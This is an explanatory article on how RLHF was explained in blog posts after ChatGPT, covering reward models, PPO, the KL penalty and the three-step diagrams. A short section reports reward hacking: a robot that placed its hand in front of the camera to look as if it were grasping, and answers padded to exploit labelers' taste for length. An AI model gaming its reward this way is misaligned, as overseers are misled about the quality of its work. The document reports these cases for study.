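# Blog explainers of reinforcement learning from human feedback after ChatGPT, 2022–2023

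## What is RLHF, and why did so many people want it explained after ChatGPT?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a model on human preferences. People compare several outputs and pick the better ones, a reward model learns from their choices to score any output, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of RLHF in 2017 for video games and simulated robots. It became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. In the months that followed, companies and individual engineers published explainers for readers who had not read the research papers.

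RLHF suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule. *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explainer published in December 2022 by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, starts from this difficulty. A story should be inventive, an informative passage should be true and code should run, but nobody has a formula that covers all three. Language models learn instead to predict the next word of a web page. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called that objective "misaligned", because users want a model that follows their instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT drew on.

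### One prompt, from base model to chatbot

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Given the prompt "How do I make pizza?", the base model may produce a recipe. But much of its training text comes from the web, where one question often follows another, so it may instead continue with "How do I make pasta? How do I make bread?" or with the opening of a forum thread about ovens. All of these are plausible continuations, and the training so far gives no preference to the useful one.

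Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (print edition July 2026) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which had been fully trained as an assistant, answered in two sentences.

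Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step towards such an assistant. A person writes a good answer to the pizza question, with quantities for the dough and an oven temperature, and the model learns to predict each next token of that answer. After this training, the model responds to a question with an answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

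Learning by imitating written examples has limits. An example shows one acceptable answer but not how much better it is than another. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's open chat model, adds that annotators vary considerably in how well they write. A model that imitates them learns from their poor work as well as their good work, and its writing is limited by the skill of the best annotators. Judging is easier than writing, and people can pick the better of two answers that they could not have written.

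The next step is to collect human judgments. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the pizza question. One is a six-step recipe, and another spends two paragraphs on the history of Naples before recommending a ready-made base. A person prefers the recipe. That choice, stored with the prompt and the two answers, is one item of preference data. People compare answers instead of scoring them because, as Hugging Face explains, different people's scores are noisy and do not share a scale. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The labelers agreed roughly 73% of the time.

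The reward model learns from these pairs. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, and training pushes the recipe's score above the score of the essay on Naples. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can also score a pizza answer that no person has read. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a fine-tuned language model by removing the layer that produces tokens and training the rest to output a score.

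The next stage is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The part that chooses the actions is called the policy. In RLHF, this is the language model being trained, and each action is the choice of a token. The policy receives the pizza prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores the finished text. Suppose the answer scores 2.1, and the policy's answers to similar questions usually score about 1.5. The update then makes the tokens of that answer slightly more likely. A score of 0.8 would have made them less likely. The policy then moves on to another prompt. Nobody needs to label anything at this stage, and the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for it came without human answers or rankings.

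Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that uses these scores to update the model's parameters. It keeps a running estimate of the expected score, and the model learns from how far its actual scores fall above or below that estimate. PPO also limits how much the model can change in a single update, since a large change based on a few noisy scores can ruin it.

Many small steps in the same direction can still move the policy far from where it started, and PPO alone does not prevent that. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The training program compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the tokens the policy writes, and deducts from the reward an amount that grows, on average, as those probabilities move apart. This deduction is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of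 the difference between probability distributions. If the sentence "Enjoy your delicious homemade pizza!" earned a good score and the policy began to write it five times in a row, the reference model would assign the repetition a very low probability, and the deduction could cancel the gain.

For a long time, there was little published work on what happens without the penalty. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook and co-wrote the Hugging Face post, said in the Latent Space podcast episode *RLHF 201* that many practitioners nonetheless knew that training without it "just doesn't work at all".

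### Why a model stands in for the judge

Reinforcement learning needs far too many scores for a person to judge every answer the policy writes. Lambert told Latent Space that the policy's environment should be a human, but that collecting people's reactions to tens of thousands of prompts and feeding them into a running training job was very far from working. A reward model can score answers immediately and at any time, using only computing power.

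A reward model predicts the preferences of the people it learned from fairly well, though Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had seen about 72% of the time and those of other labelers about 70% of the time, roughly the rate at which two labelers agreed with each other. They state that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of OpenAI's labelers and researchers, not to a broader notion of human values. The accuracy figures also come from the kind of answers that labelers saw, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing the policy towards answers that score higher than those.

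Two terms describe what can go wrong with a proxy. Overoptimization is training against a reward model past the point where its score tracks real quality, so the score keeps rising while quality falls. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting faults in the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, if labelers tend to favour long answers, a policy can raise its score by padding a pizza recipe without improving it.

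### The method's origin in 2017

Researchers developed RLHF because they worried about rewards that are only proxies for what people want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) discussed tasks such as cleaning a table, for which a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that satisfies the reward but not the person who wrote it. They linked this problem to wider concern about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. They proposed learning the reward from people, who watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported that a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 such judgments. The judgments took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. DeepMind (2017), OpenAI's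 partner in the work, gave the same motive in its announcement, warning that a goal that is even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour.

The method's inventors reported at once that it could reward behavior that only looked right to the human judges. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. In 2019 and 2020, other OpenAI teams applied the method to language, first to continue text in a given style and then to write summaries. In March 2022, InstructGPT extended it to requests of all kinds.

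### A famous product and two paragraphs of method

OpenAI released ChatGPT without a technical paper. In a blog post, OpenAI (2022) described the training in two paragraphs and a three-step diagram. The company wrote that ChatGPT was a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and used the same methods, "with slight differences in the data collection setup".

In OpenAI's post on ChatGPT, the company explained that human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, had trainers rank alternative replies, trained reward models on the rankings, applied PPO and repeated the process several times. It started from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI listed wordiness among the chatbot's limitations and traced it partly to trainers who preferred longer answers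 and partly to "well-known over-optimization issues". The post did not include the number of trainers, the number of comparisons they made or the size of the models.

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. A reader quoted a Reuters report of this estimate in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post by Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper. The discussion there was about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. One commenter credited it with most of the success, as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano disagreed. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect after supervised training on good dialogues, and that it mattered more that ChatGPT spoke directly to ordinary users and was easy to access.

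The published evidence could not settle how much RLHF contributed. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. But *How ChatGPT actually works*, an explainer from the speech-recognition company AssemblyAI, pointed out a missing control: OpenAI had not tried having labelers spend their ranking hours writing more demonstrations instead. People looked up RLHF because it was the technique OpenAI had named.

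What they found was the InstructGPT paper, which is detailed but takes a good deal for granted. Its methods section introduces PPO with a citation and calls the training setup a "bandit environment", a term from reinforcement learning for a problem with one choice and one reward, after which the episode ends. Many people who worked on language had little use for such words before. Reinforcement learning had grown up around games and robots, and its terms needed translating:

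| Term | In an Atari game | In RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The program that plays | The language model in training |
| Action | A move of the joystick | The choice of the next token |
| Environment | The game | A supply of prompts, with the reward model as judge |
| Reward | Points scored | The reward model's score, less the KL penalty |

More than terminology separated the fields. Hugging Face recalled that training a language model with reinforcement learning had long seemed impossible, for both engineering and algorithmic reasons. In July 2023, *Llama 2* acknowledged that many of its researchers had at first preferred supervised data, and that reinforcement learning had seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to people in language processing. The researchers changed their minds after seeing how well it worked for its cost.

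The people who knew both fields had often come from robotics. Lambert had written a doctoral thesis in robotics. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, had switched from neuroscience to machine learning and robotics as a graduate student at Berkeley, and he led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke of the university's news service. A language engineer who wanted to learn what they knew could choose between papers from two literatures. Similarly, a reinforcement learning specialist had to learn about pretraining and tokens.

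A blog post could cover both in half an hour's reading, but only with some guesswork. AssemblyAI told its readers that the details of ChatGPT were unpublished and that its account relied on the InstructGPT paper. For a detail the paper didn't cover, it wrote that OpenAI had "presumably" started from a model named text-davinci-003. That was probably wrong. A commenter on Christiano's post, citing OpenAI's index of models, noted that text-davinci-003 had already been trained with PPO against a reward model. It had also come out only days before ChatGPT.

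## Who wrote the explainers, and what does each one teach?

Hugging Face published *Illustrating RLHF* on 9 December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT came out. Nathan Lambert, Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla wrote the post. Lambert, the first author, helped build the company's RLHF research team, according to *SDS 791*, a SuperDataScience podcast episode on which he was the guest. The four wrote for people who already worked with language models. They mention cross entropy, the standard loss for predicting tokens, in the second paragraph without defining it, and they cover PPO in a few sentences, noting that plenty of guides exist. They began by asking ChatGPT to explain RLHF, found its answer surprisingly good but incomplete, and set out to fill the gaps.

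The explainer divides training into three steps: pretraining a language model, gathering data to train a reward model, and fine-tuning the language model with reinforcement learning. It treats supervised fine-tuning as an optional improvement to the starting model rather than a separate step.

Much of the post compares laboratories' methods, which were otherwise described in separate papers. Hugging Face reports that OpenAI paired a language model of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion, that Anthropic used between 10 and 52 billion for both, and that DeepMind used 70 billion for both. It suggests that a reward model needs about as much capacity to understand a text as another model needs to write it. OpenAI's reward model, about a thirtieth the size of its language model, does not fit that suggestion well. Hugging Face also notes that DeepMind trained one model with synchronous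 advantage actor-critic instead of PPO, so PPO was common but not required.

The four acknowledge that no starting model was clearly best, that the number of parameters to freeze during training was an open problem, and that few papers had described repeating the whole cycle with fresh human rankings. Most applications used about 50,000 labelled comparisons, which academic laboratories could probably not afford, and only one large public dataset existed for a general language model. The future work they propose is mainly on better reinforcement learning algorithms.

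After the three steps, a section on software recommends three code libraries, two of them connected to the authors. TRL, which fine-tunes models from Hugging Face's own collection, began as von Werra's project. CarperAI, the group to which Castricato and Havrilla belonged, built trlX as an expanded version of TRL for models of up to 33 billion parameters. The third library, RL4LMs, came from elsewhere, and the authors praise it for testing in some 2,000 experiments. They also name an algorithm called implicit language Q-learning, which trlX already offered, as a promising way to avoid scoring every new text. All this software was free, and the advice was reasonable for a reader who wanted to try RLHF that month, but the post was partly an announcement of tools.

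The post ends with a long reading list that goes back to TAMER, a 2008 method in which people scored an agent's actions one by one. Hugging Face also hosted a lecture that expanded on the post on 13 December, four days after publication.

### Other explainers of the first winter

Marco Ramponi wrote *How ChatGPT actually works* for AssemblyAI later that December, for people who had tried the chatbot and wondered how it worked. He starts by distinguishing capability, which is how well a model meets its training objective, from alignment, which is whether that objective is what people want. A bird classifier, he explains, can do well on its training loss and still misidentify too many birds. He then describes three steps, beginning with supervised fine-tuning, before covering OpenAI's evaluation and a list of shortcomings. He calls ChatGPT the first use of RLHF in a production model, although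 text-davinci-003 came out a few days earlier.

Ayush Thakur's *Understanding Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, published by Weights & Biases, traces the history of the method for readers new to reinforcement learning. It reviews two OpenAI papers, the 2017 work on games and robots and the 2020 work on summaries. Thakur admits that the 2017 paper confused him and that RLHF made sense only once he saw it applied to language. His final note, for readers with a background in supervised learning, is that the policy generates the data in reinforcement learning, whereas a supervised dataset is fixed. Unlike most of the other explainers, the article mentions that annotators rated their confidence on a nine-point scale as well as choosing the better summary. Weights & Biases, Thakur's employer, sells software for tracking machine learning experiments, and the article closes by inviting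 readers to try it.

On 16 January 2023 the technology blog TechTalks published *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* for general readers. Its example is a robot that cooks pizza. A program can measure the thickness of the crust and the amount of cheese, but a person has to taste the result. The example shows why human feedback is needed, but in it people score pizzas throughout training, whereas in RLHF for language models a reward model does most of the scoring. TechTalks also discussed cost, predicting that smaller companies would have to rely on public datasets and material from web forums. A reader asked in the comments how a single reward for a sentence of 16 tokens is divided among the tokens. Nobody had replied on the page, and few of the explainers address the question.

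The gentlest introduction is *The Road to ChatGPT* (Ramakrishnan, 2023), a slide deck dated 5 March by Rama Ramakrishnan of the MIT Sloan School of Management, which assumes no technical knowledge. He first shows a table of possible next words after "The cat sat on the", with "mat" at 0.2 and "fridge" at 0.05, and compares choosing a word to rolling a weighted die. He later uses the die to explain how one model can give several different answers to the same question for people to rank. He also goes through three training steps and gives the quantity of data for each. In his made-up example, the reward model gives 0.02 to an answer that ignores a request about the moon landing and 0.95 to one that a six-year-old could follow. He warns twice that he has traded accuracy for intuition, and he leaves out the KL penalty, among other things.

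### Goldberg's three arguments

These posts justified RLHF mainly as the cheaper method, because people can rank answers faster than they can write them. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, argued in an April note, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), that a company would still need reinforcement learning even if it could afford any number of written answers. He had been puzzled by this question himself, and he credited his main argument to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. He used "reinforcement learning" broadly, for any training in which the model writes its own answers and something outside it scores them, while many researchers use the term only for a particular family of algorithms.

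Goldberg's argument from diversity is that a question has many good answers, but supervised training shows the model only one and penalises any other wording, even one with the same meaning. The demonstrator's phrasing may also be hard for the model to learn when it could already produce an equally good one. In reinforcement learning, a scorer would accept either phrasing. Goldberg was still unconvinced by this argument, because supervised training works well in practice and reinforcement learning is difficult.

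Later evidence mostly favours his doubts. Ramponi (2023), in *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works (And How Things May Go Wrong)*, describes LIMA, a model built from Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with only 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations. People who compared its answers with those of heavily trained models, including GPT-4, rated it remarkably well, so penalising alternative wordings had evidently not badly harmed it. Ramponi adds that RLHF reduces the variety of a model's output, because training concentrates probability on the kinds of answer that score highest. This is compatible with Goldberg's argument, in which "diversity" refers to the answers a model may give during training without penalty, not to the variety of the text it produces afterwards.

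Goldberg's argument from negative feedback comes from learning theory. Suppose a teacher has the powers of two in mind and shows a pupil 2, 4 and 8. The pupil concludes that the rule is "even numbers", and no further correct example will contradict that. If the pupil can propose 6 and be told "no", he discovers the mistake at once. Demonstrations are like the teacher's list, and a careless demonstrator can leave the model with a wrong rule by omitting the cases that would expose it. A model that tries out answers and has them scored can test its own guesses. Goldberg believed this was part of the reason for using reinforcement learning. He noted that the proof assumes a teacher who always answers truthfully, and a reward model, which has learned from people who often disagree, is less reliable.

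Lambert reached a similar view from practice in mid-2023, in *How RLHF actually works*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. To teach a model to refuse a harmful request, a developer can pair a refusal with an answer that complies and mark the refusal as better. The reward model learns from the difference between the two, whereas supervised training has no obvious way to use the rejected answer. But a reward model isn't the only way to use both answers. In Ahead of AI's *LLM Training*, Sebastian Raschka describes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from May 2023 that adjusts the language model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its inventors reported that people often preferred the results to those of PPO. Negative feedback is therefore a good reason to collect comparisons, but a weaker reason to have the model learn by trial and error. Goldberg's broad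 definition obscured this distinction.

Goldberg gave most weight to hallucination, a model's habit of stating invented facts. He separated requests to answer from a supplied text, requests that call for the model's own knowledge, and requests for something creative. His argument concerns the second kind. Suppose supervised training includes a question about who was mayor of a small town in 1954, along with the correct name. If the base model already picked up the name from its training text, this teaches it to answer from what it knows. If it didn't, at best it memorises one more fact, and at worst it learns to supply a plausible name whether or not it knows the right one. The trainer can't tell the two cases apart, because nobody has a list of what the model knows.

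In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and invented names get low scores in the long run. Teaching it to say "I don't know" is still hard, because a model that never says this can never get a reward for it. Goldberg proposed starting with some supervised examples of such replies, then scoring correct answers very high, abstentions fairly low and wrong answers strongly negative. He did not think anyone had solved the opposite problem, a model that abstains too often.

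He therefore warned about training open models on ChatGPT's answers, which many developers were doing in early 2023 in the hope of copying its abilities cheaply. An open base model has learned different facts from OpenAI's model, so this training would encourage it to invent facts it lacks and to answer "I don't know" to some questions it could answer correctly.

The InstructGPT results do not test Goldberg's claim about knowledge, though they seem to contradict the argument from hallucination. Ramponi and Lambert both point out that OpenAI's model hallucinated more after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. But as AssemblyAI had explained in December, OpenAI's evaluators counted hallucinations on closed-domain tasks, where the facts should come from a supplied text. Goldberg had treated such requests separately and thought that supervised training handled them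 well.

A greater difficulty is that the model is penalized for an invention only if somebody notices it. Lambert did annotation work every few months, and in Interconnects he described comparing two polished answers of several paragraphs each, with a gut feeling about whether the dates were right. Developers had annotators check facts for only part of the data, if any. Lambert concluded that RLHF does not make subtle factual corrections, and that it gained its reputation for reducing hallucination partly because annotators easily spot odd formatting and repeated phrases. The earlier argument holds when the reward depends on whether an answer is true, but the preference data of 2023 seldom supplied such a reward. Goldberg's own suggestion for cheaper training would have come closer, because a second model would check the content of each new answer directly against a reference answer written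 by a person.

Comparisons of the two kinds of training have since turned to other questions. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of the course that accompanies his textbook, RLHF Book, discusses why reinforcement learning generalises and why supervised fine-tuning forgets.

### Chip Huyen's post of May 2023

Chip Huyen, a machine learning engineer who wrote a textbook on machine learning systems, published her explainer on her own website on 2 May 2023. She did not promote any library or product in it. She wrote that people usually credited ChatGPT's success to its scale or its convenient chat window and overlooked the technical ideas that made it work. She assumed no specialised knowledge of language processing or reinforcement learning.

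Huyen describes three phases, which are pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and divides the last into training a reward model and optimising against it. For each phase, she explains the goal and the intuition first, then puts the mathematics in a separate block that readers can skip. Each block gives the type of learning task, the kind and amount of data, the symbols, and the quantity to minimise or maximise. This layout suits both a manager who wants the outline and a student who wants the objective function. She puts digressions in collapsible side notes.

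She gives a sense of scale that the other posts mostly lack. Pretraining used 98% of the computing power and data for InstructGPT, so she presents the later phases as ways of unlocking abilities that the base model already has. She calculates that a trillion tokens is equivalent to 15 million books. For supervised fine-tuning, she compares InstructGPT's data with that of open projects, from the 15,000 pairs that Databricks employees wrote to about 88,000 from OpenAssistant volunteers.

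Huyen says OpenAI used about 14,500 written answers, while Ramakrishnan counted 12,500 and Ramponi guessed 12,000 to 15,000. Huyen also gives 50,000 prompts for the reward model, but the InstructGPT paper's training set had 33,000. She probably included the prompts that OpenAI held back for validation. The difference matters little for understanding the method, but it affects her estimate of 300,000 to 1.8 million comparisons.

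She also reproduces a question from Anthropic's public dataset about how to get a dog high, with the answer the annotator chose and the one they rejected, and says she prefers the rejected one. She takes this as a sign that no single formula can capture human preferences, because they differ from person to person. This example introduces the weakness of preference data better than a statistic on agreement would, because readers can check which answer they prefer.

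Huyen said that she had not found an argument she considered foolproof for why RLHF beats supervised fine-tuning. In a side note, she summarized Goldberg's three arguments as hypotheses. Her summary is clear and adds a neat example for the diversity hypothesis. If a model is asked for an example of a language and answers "Java", the answer may count as wrong because the demonstration said "Spanish". But the summary gives all three arguments the same standing and omits that Goldberg found the first unconvincing and thought the third amounted to a proof.

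Huyen returns to hallucination at the end and treats it more critically. She reports two explanations, DeepMind researchers' suggestion that models do not understand the causes and effects of their own actions and Schulman's view that the problem comes from the mismatch between what the annotator knows and what the model knows. Schulman's remedy depends on a model knowing whether it knows something, which Huyen calls a big claim. She then cites the InstructGPT result as evidence against the hope that RLHF would help, without saying what kind of task OpenAI measured it on. She had also written a section on the limitations of RLHF but saved it for another post because this one was too long.

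### Second looks, May 2023 to spring 2024

On 3 May, one day after Huyen's post, AssemblyAI published *The Full Story of Large Language Models and RLHF* (Ramponi, 2023), a long guide that assumes even less background knowledge. It explains neural networks, the transformer architecture and the growth of models before reaching RLHF about two thirds of the way through. Ramponi also explains that a base model can imitate any of the countless voices on the web, from an encyclopedia to an extremist, and that small changes in a prompt may switch it from one to another. RLHF makes the choice of voice more predictable and the output less varied. He oversimplifies when he says that PPO prevents overoptimization by limiting the size of each update, because the KL penalty is mainly responsible for that.

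Lambert's *How RLHF actually works* dates from the middle of 2023 and is the most revealing of the later posts, because he had also led the first. He wrote that until the week before, when asked why RLHF works, he would have said that no one knows. He was writing for developers of open models who were trying to reproduce RLHF, and he covered the base model, the preference data, the reinforcement learning and the effects of scale. In December 2022, he and his Hugging Face co-authors had looked to better algorithms for progress. Six months later he called preference data the most central part, and described RLHF as a change of style combined with a filter on topics. He also explained that few open versions existed because the reward model must be trained on every kind of text the policy will be asked to produce, and the training prompts must cover the same range. Staff at well-known companies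 told him that his account "checks out", though he names none of them.

Raschka wrote his article in autumn 2023 for his newsletter, Ahead of AI, a personal project that he asks readers to support by buying his books. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with InstructGPT. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and went through five rounds of RLHF. It also used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and learns from the one that scores highest. Raschka then lists six alternatives to the standard method, including DPO and feedback from AI systems instead of people. He withheld judgment on them because no model trained without RLHF yet competed with Llama 2. He counts supervised fine-tuning both as the second stage of training a chatbot and as the first step of RLHF, a duplication he points out himself.

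Cameron Wolfe, then director of AI at the company Rebuy, covered similar ground at greater length in *The Story of RLHF*, which cites papers from October 2023. He expects some knowledge of reinforcement learning and links to his earlier posts for readers without it. He adds a connection between RLHF and the older problem of measuring the quality of writing. Researchers used to score a summary by counting the words it shared with a reference summary, although a good summary may share few words with the reference. Wolfe argues that supervised training has the same fault, since it rewards likeness to a human text instead of quality. He is among the most enthusiastic of these writers and describes reward models as surprisingly accurate judges.

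Hugging Face had turned from concepts to code by 24 October 2023, when it published *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. The post reproduces the results of OpenAI's 2019 program and lists the small programming decisions needed to match them. The list is useful only to people who have already understood the explainers and found that they could not build a working system from them. In the spring of 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT's release, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* that nobody had yet produced a fully open replication of ChatGPT's fine-tuning.

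### Texts that changed after publication

Anyone who uses these posts as evidence of what people knew in a given month has to allow for revision. Several contain material that is later than the date at the top:

| Post | Date shown | Later material |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, *Illustrating RLHF* | 9 December 2022 | *Llama 2* (July 2023) in the reading list |
| AssemblyAI, *How ChatGPT actually works* | December 2022 | Links to Ramponi's 2023 article on the limits of RLHF |
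| Weights & Biases | Created 2 November, edited 15 May, no years | ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022 |
| Ramponi, on the limits of RLHF | 3 April 2023 | LIMA (May 2023) and "universal" jailbreak prompts (July 2023) |

Hugging Face changed more than the post's reading list. The authors thank Robert Kirk for correcting factual errors about particular implementations, and Igor Kotenkov for finding a technical error in the KL penalty that affected the formula, the diagram and the description. Early readers therefore learned a faulty version of the penalty. The recommended citation still gives the year as 2022, so a student who cites the post today may date the corrected text to December 2022.

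Ramponi's article on limits was probably misdated rather than revised. Plushcap, an index of company blogs, dates it 3 August 2023 in the entry *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works (And How Things May Go Wrong)*, and that date would fit everything the article cites. Plushcap's entry for the May guide, *The Full Story of Large Language Models and RLHF*, gives the same date as AssemblyAI. If August is right, AssemblyAI's most critical piece came out three months after Huyen's post, not one month before it, and the company later added the links to it in the December and May articles. Raschka avoided the problem by announcing that he would update his list of alternatives regularly.

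## What do the three-step diagrams show, and where did they come from?

Nearly every explainer presents training as a series of stages, often with a diagram. Most of the diagrams derive from figures that OpenAI's researchers drew between 2017 and 2022. The number of stages usually stayed at three, but the stages themselves changed.

### From a loop to three panels

Christiano and colleagues drew their 2017 method as a loop. Their figure has boxes for the reinforcement learning algorithm, the environment and the reward predictor, which later papers call the reward model. The algorithm sends actions to the environment, which returns observations to both the algorithm and the reward predictor. The predictor then sends its estimate of the reward to the algorithm. Human feedback enters from outside, through the predictor. In the text, they describe three processes that run at the same time: the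 agent acts and learns, people compare clips of its behaviour, and the predictor learns from their comparisons. *How chatGPT works*, a later online guide, calls this a "three-step feedback cycle", close to the wording of OpenAI's 2017 announcement. RLHF was therefore described in three parts before anyone used it to train a chatbot, but those parts formed a loop.

In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Its figure has two panels, one for training the reward model and one for training the policy. In the first, the policy writes four continuations of a text's opening. The reward model scores all four, a human labeler judges them, and the scores and the judgment together determine the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In the second, the policy writes one continuation, the reward model scores it,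 and the score determines the policy's loss. According to the caption, the two processes are "interleaved" in the online case, in which people label new outputs while the policy is still learning.

The row of three panels dates from 2020, when Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They had reason to separate the work into stages, because in the 2019 project labelers and researchers had disagreed about quality, and the models had learned to write summaries that only the labelers liked. The 2020 team trained its labelers closely, sent them large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches. Collecting feedback became a separate, bounded task, which is probably why it got its own panel.

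The left-hand panel of the figure by Stiennon and colleagues shows feedback collection in four boxes. A Reddit post is taken from a dataset, several policies summarise it, two of the summaries are selected, and a person judges which is better, with the result shown as "j is better than k". In the middle panel, the reward model takes the post and both summaries and calculates a reward for each summary. A loss based on the two rewards and the human judgement is then used to update the reward model. In the right-hand panel, the policy summarises a new post, the reward model scores the summary, and PPO uses the score to update the policy.

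The loss formula in the middle panel is missing a minus sign in front. The panel gives the loss as log(σ(rⱼ − rₖ)), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss, so using this formula would push the preferred summary's reward down. The minus sign is also missing from the text of the conference version, but Stiennon and colleagues include it in the text of their preprint.

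The figure leaves out supervised fine-tuning. The team counted its three steps from a model it had already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. It wrote that the steps "can be repeated iteratively", although in practice it revised its procedures as labels came in and did not repeat an exact cycle. The figure has no arrow from the right-hand panel back to the left-hand one. Its only sign of repetition is the box in which "various policies" generate summaries, because one of them was the current policy, trained in the previous round.

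OpenAI's blog post on this work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, describes two stages instead of three, first training a reward model and then fine-tuning a language model to score well on it.

### The InstructGPT figure and its reuse for ChatGPT

The best-known three-step diagram comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. OpenAI published one version on 27 January 2022 in its announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, and another in the research paper that followed in March.

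The paper's figure has three columns, each headed by a step number and read from top to bottom. In the first column, a prompt is taken from a dataset. The example prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. A labeler writes a good answer, which begins by saying that some people went to the moon. This answer is then used to fine-tune GPT-3.

The second column uses the same prompt with four model outputs, marked A to D. Output A starts explaining gravity, B starts explaining war, C calls the moon a natural satellite, and D says that people went to the moon. A labeler ranks D first and C second, with A and B tied for last. The ranking then trains the reward model. In the third column, a new prompt asks for a story about frogs. The policy starts with "Once upon a time", the reward model calculates a reward, and PPO uses that reward to update the policy. Ouyang and colleagues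 use blue arrows to show where data trains a model.

Compared with the 2020 figure, this one adds supervised fine-tuning as the first step and combines collecting comparisons and training the reward model into one step. The difference in tasks probably explains the added step. Reddit users had already written example summaries under their own posts, but nobody had a comparable supply of good answers to general requests. OpenAI had to pay people to write them, and the new column shows that work.

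The change also altered which steps could repeat. In 2020 the whole row was a cycle. In 2022 only steps 2 and 3 "can be iterated continuously", as Ouyang and colleagues put it, and the supervised step happens once. They add that most of their comparisons were of outputs from supervised models, with some from models already trained with PPO. These details appear in the paper's text but not in the figure.

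Even the first box, the prompt from a dataset, depends on an earlier round of training. Customers had typed most of those prompts into earlier InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone. For the first of those models, labelers had to write the prompts themselves, because people rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3. According to a footnote in the January announcement, the InstructGPT models on sale used a "slightly different training method" from the one described. The diagram therefore shows how OpenAI trained its research models, but only approximately how it trained the models customers used.

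The diagram in OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT has the same three columns. Its prompts are different from the paper's (explaining reinforcement learning to a six-year-old and writing a story about otters), and the model to fine-tune is GPT-3.5. The third column has an extra box showing that the PPO model starts as a copy of the supervised one. This is an improvement, because the paper's figure doesn't show where the policy comes from.

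The figure still shows InstructGPT's older way of collecting data, however. In it, a labeler answers a single prompt, whereas ChatGPT's trainers wrote both sides of a conversation. To collect rankings for ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and had trainers rank alternatives to it.

### One number, several sets of stages

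AssemblyAI's *How ChatGPT actually works* keeps OpenAI's three steps and the remark about repetition, explaining that step 1 happens once, while steps 2 and 3 can keep alternating.

Hugging Face started its count earlier, with pretraining, and made the reward model the second step. Its four authors were comparing several laboratories, not all of which used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Anthropic had made its starting model by distillation, training it to behave without instructions the way another model behaved with them. Hugging Face therefore treated supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's first step, as optional. The resulting diagram is more general but describes ChatGPT, the model most readers had come to learn about, less well.

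Huyen also began with pretraining, but her figure of three phases has four columns because the last phase, RLHF, spans two of them. Each column shows the kind and amount of data, the training method and the resulting model. Pretraining uses over a trillion tokens, while reinforcement learning uses between 10,000 and 100,000 prompts. Further down, she reprinted OpenAI's three-step diagram, which she called great. Her post therefore contains two different three-part divisions, and OpenAI's steps 2 and 3 together make up her phase 3.

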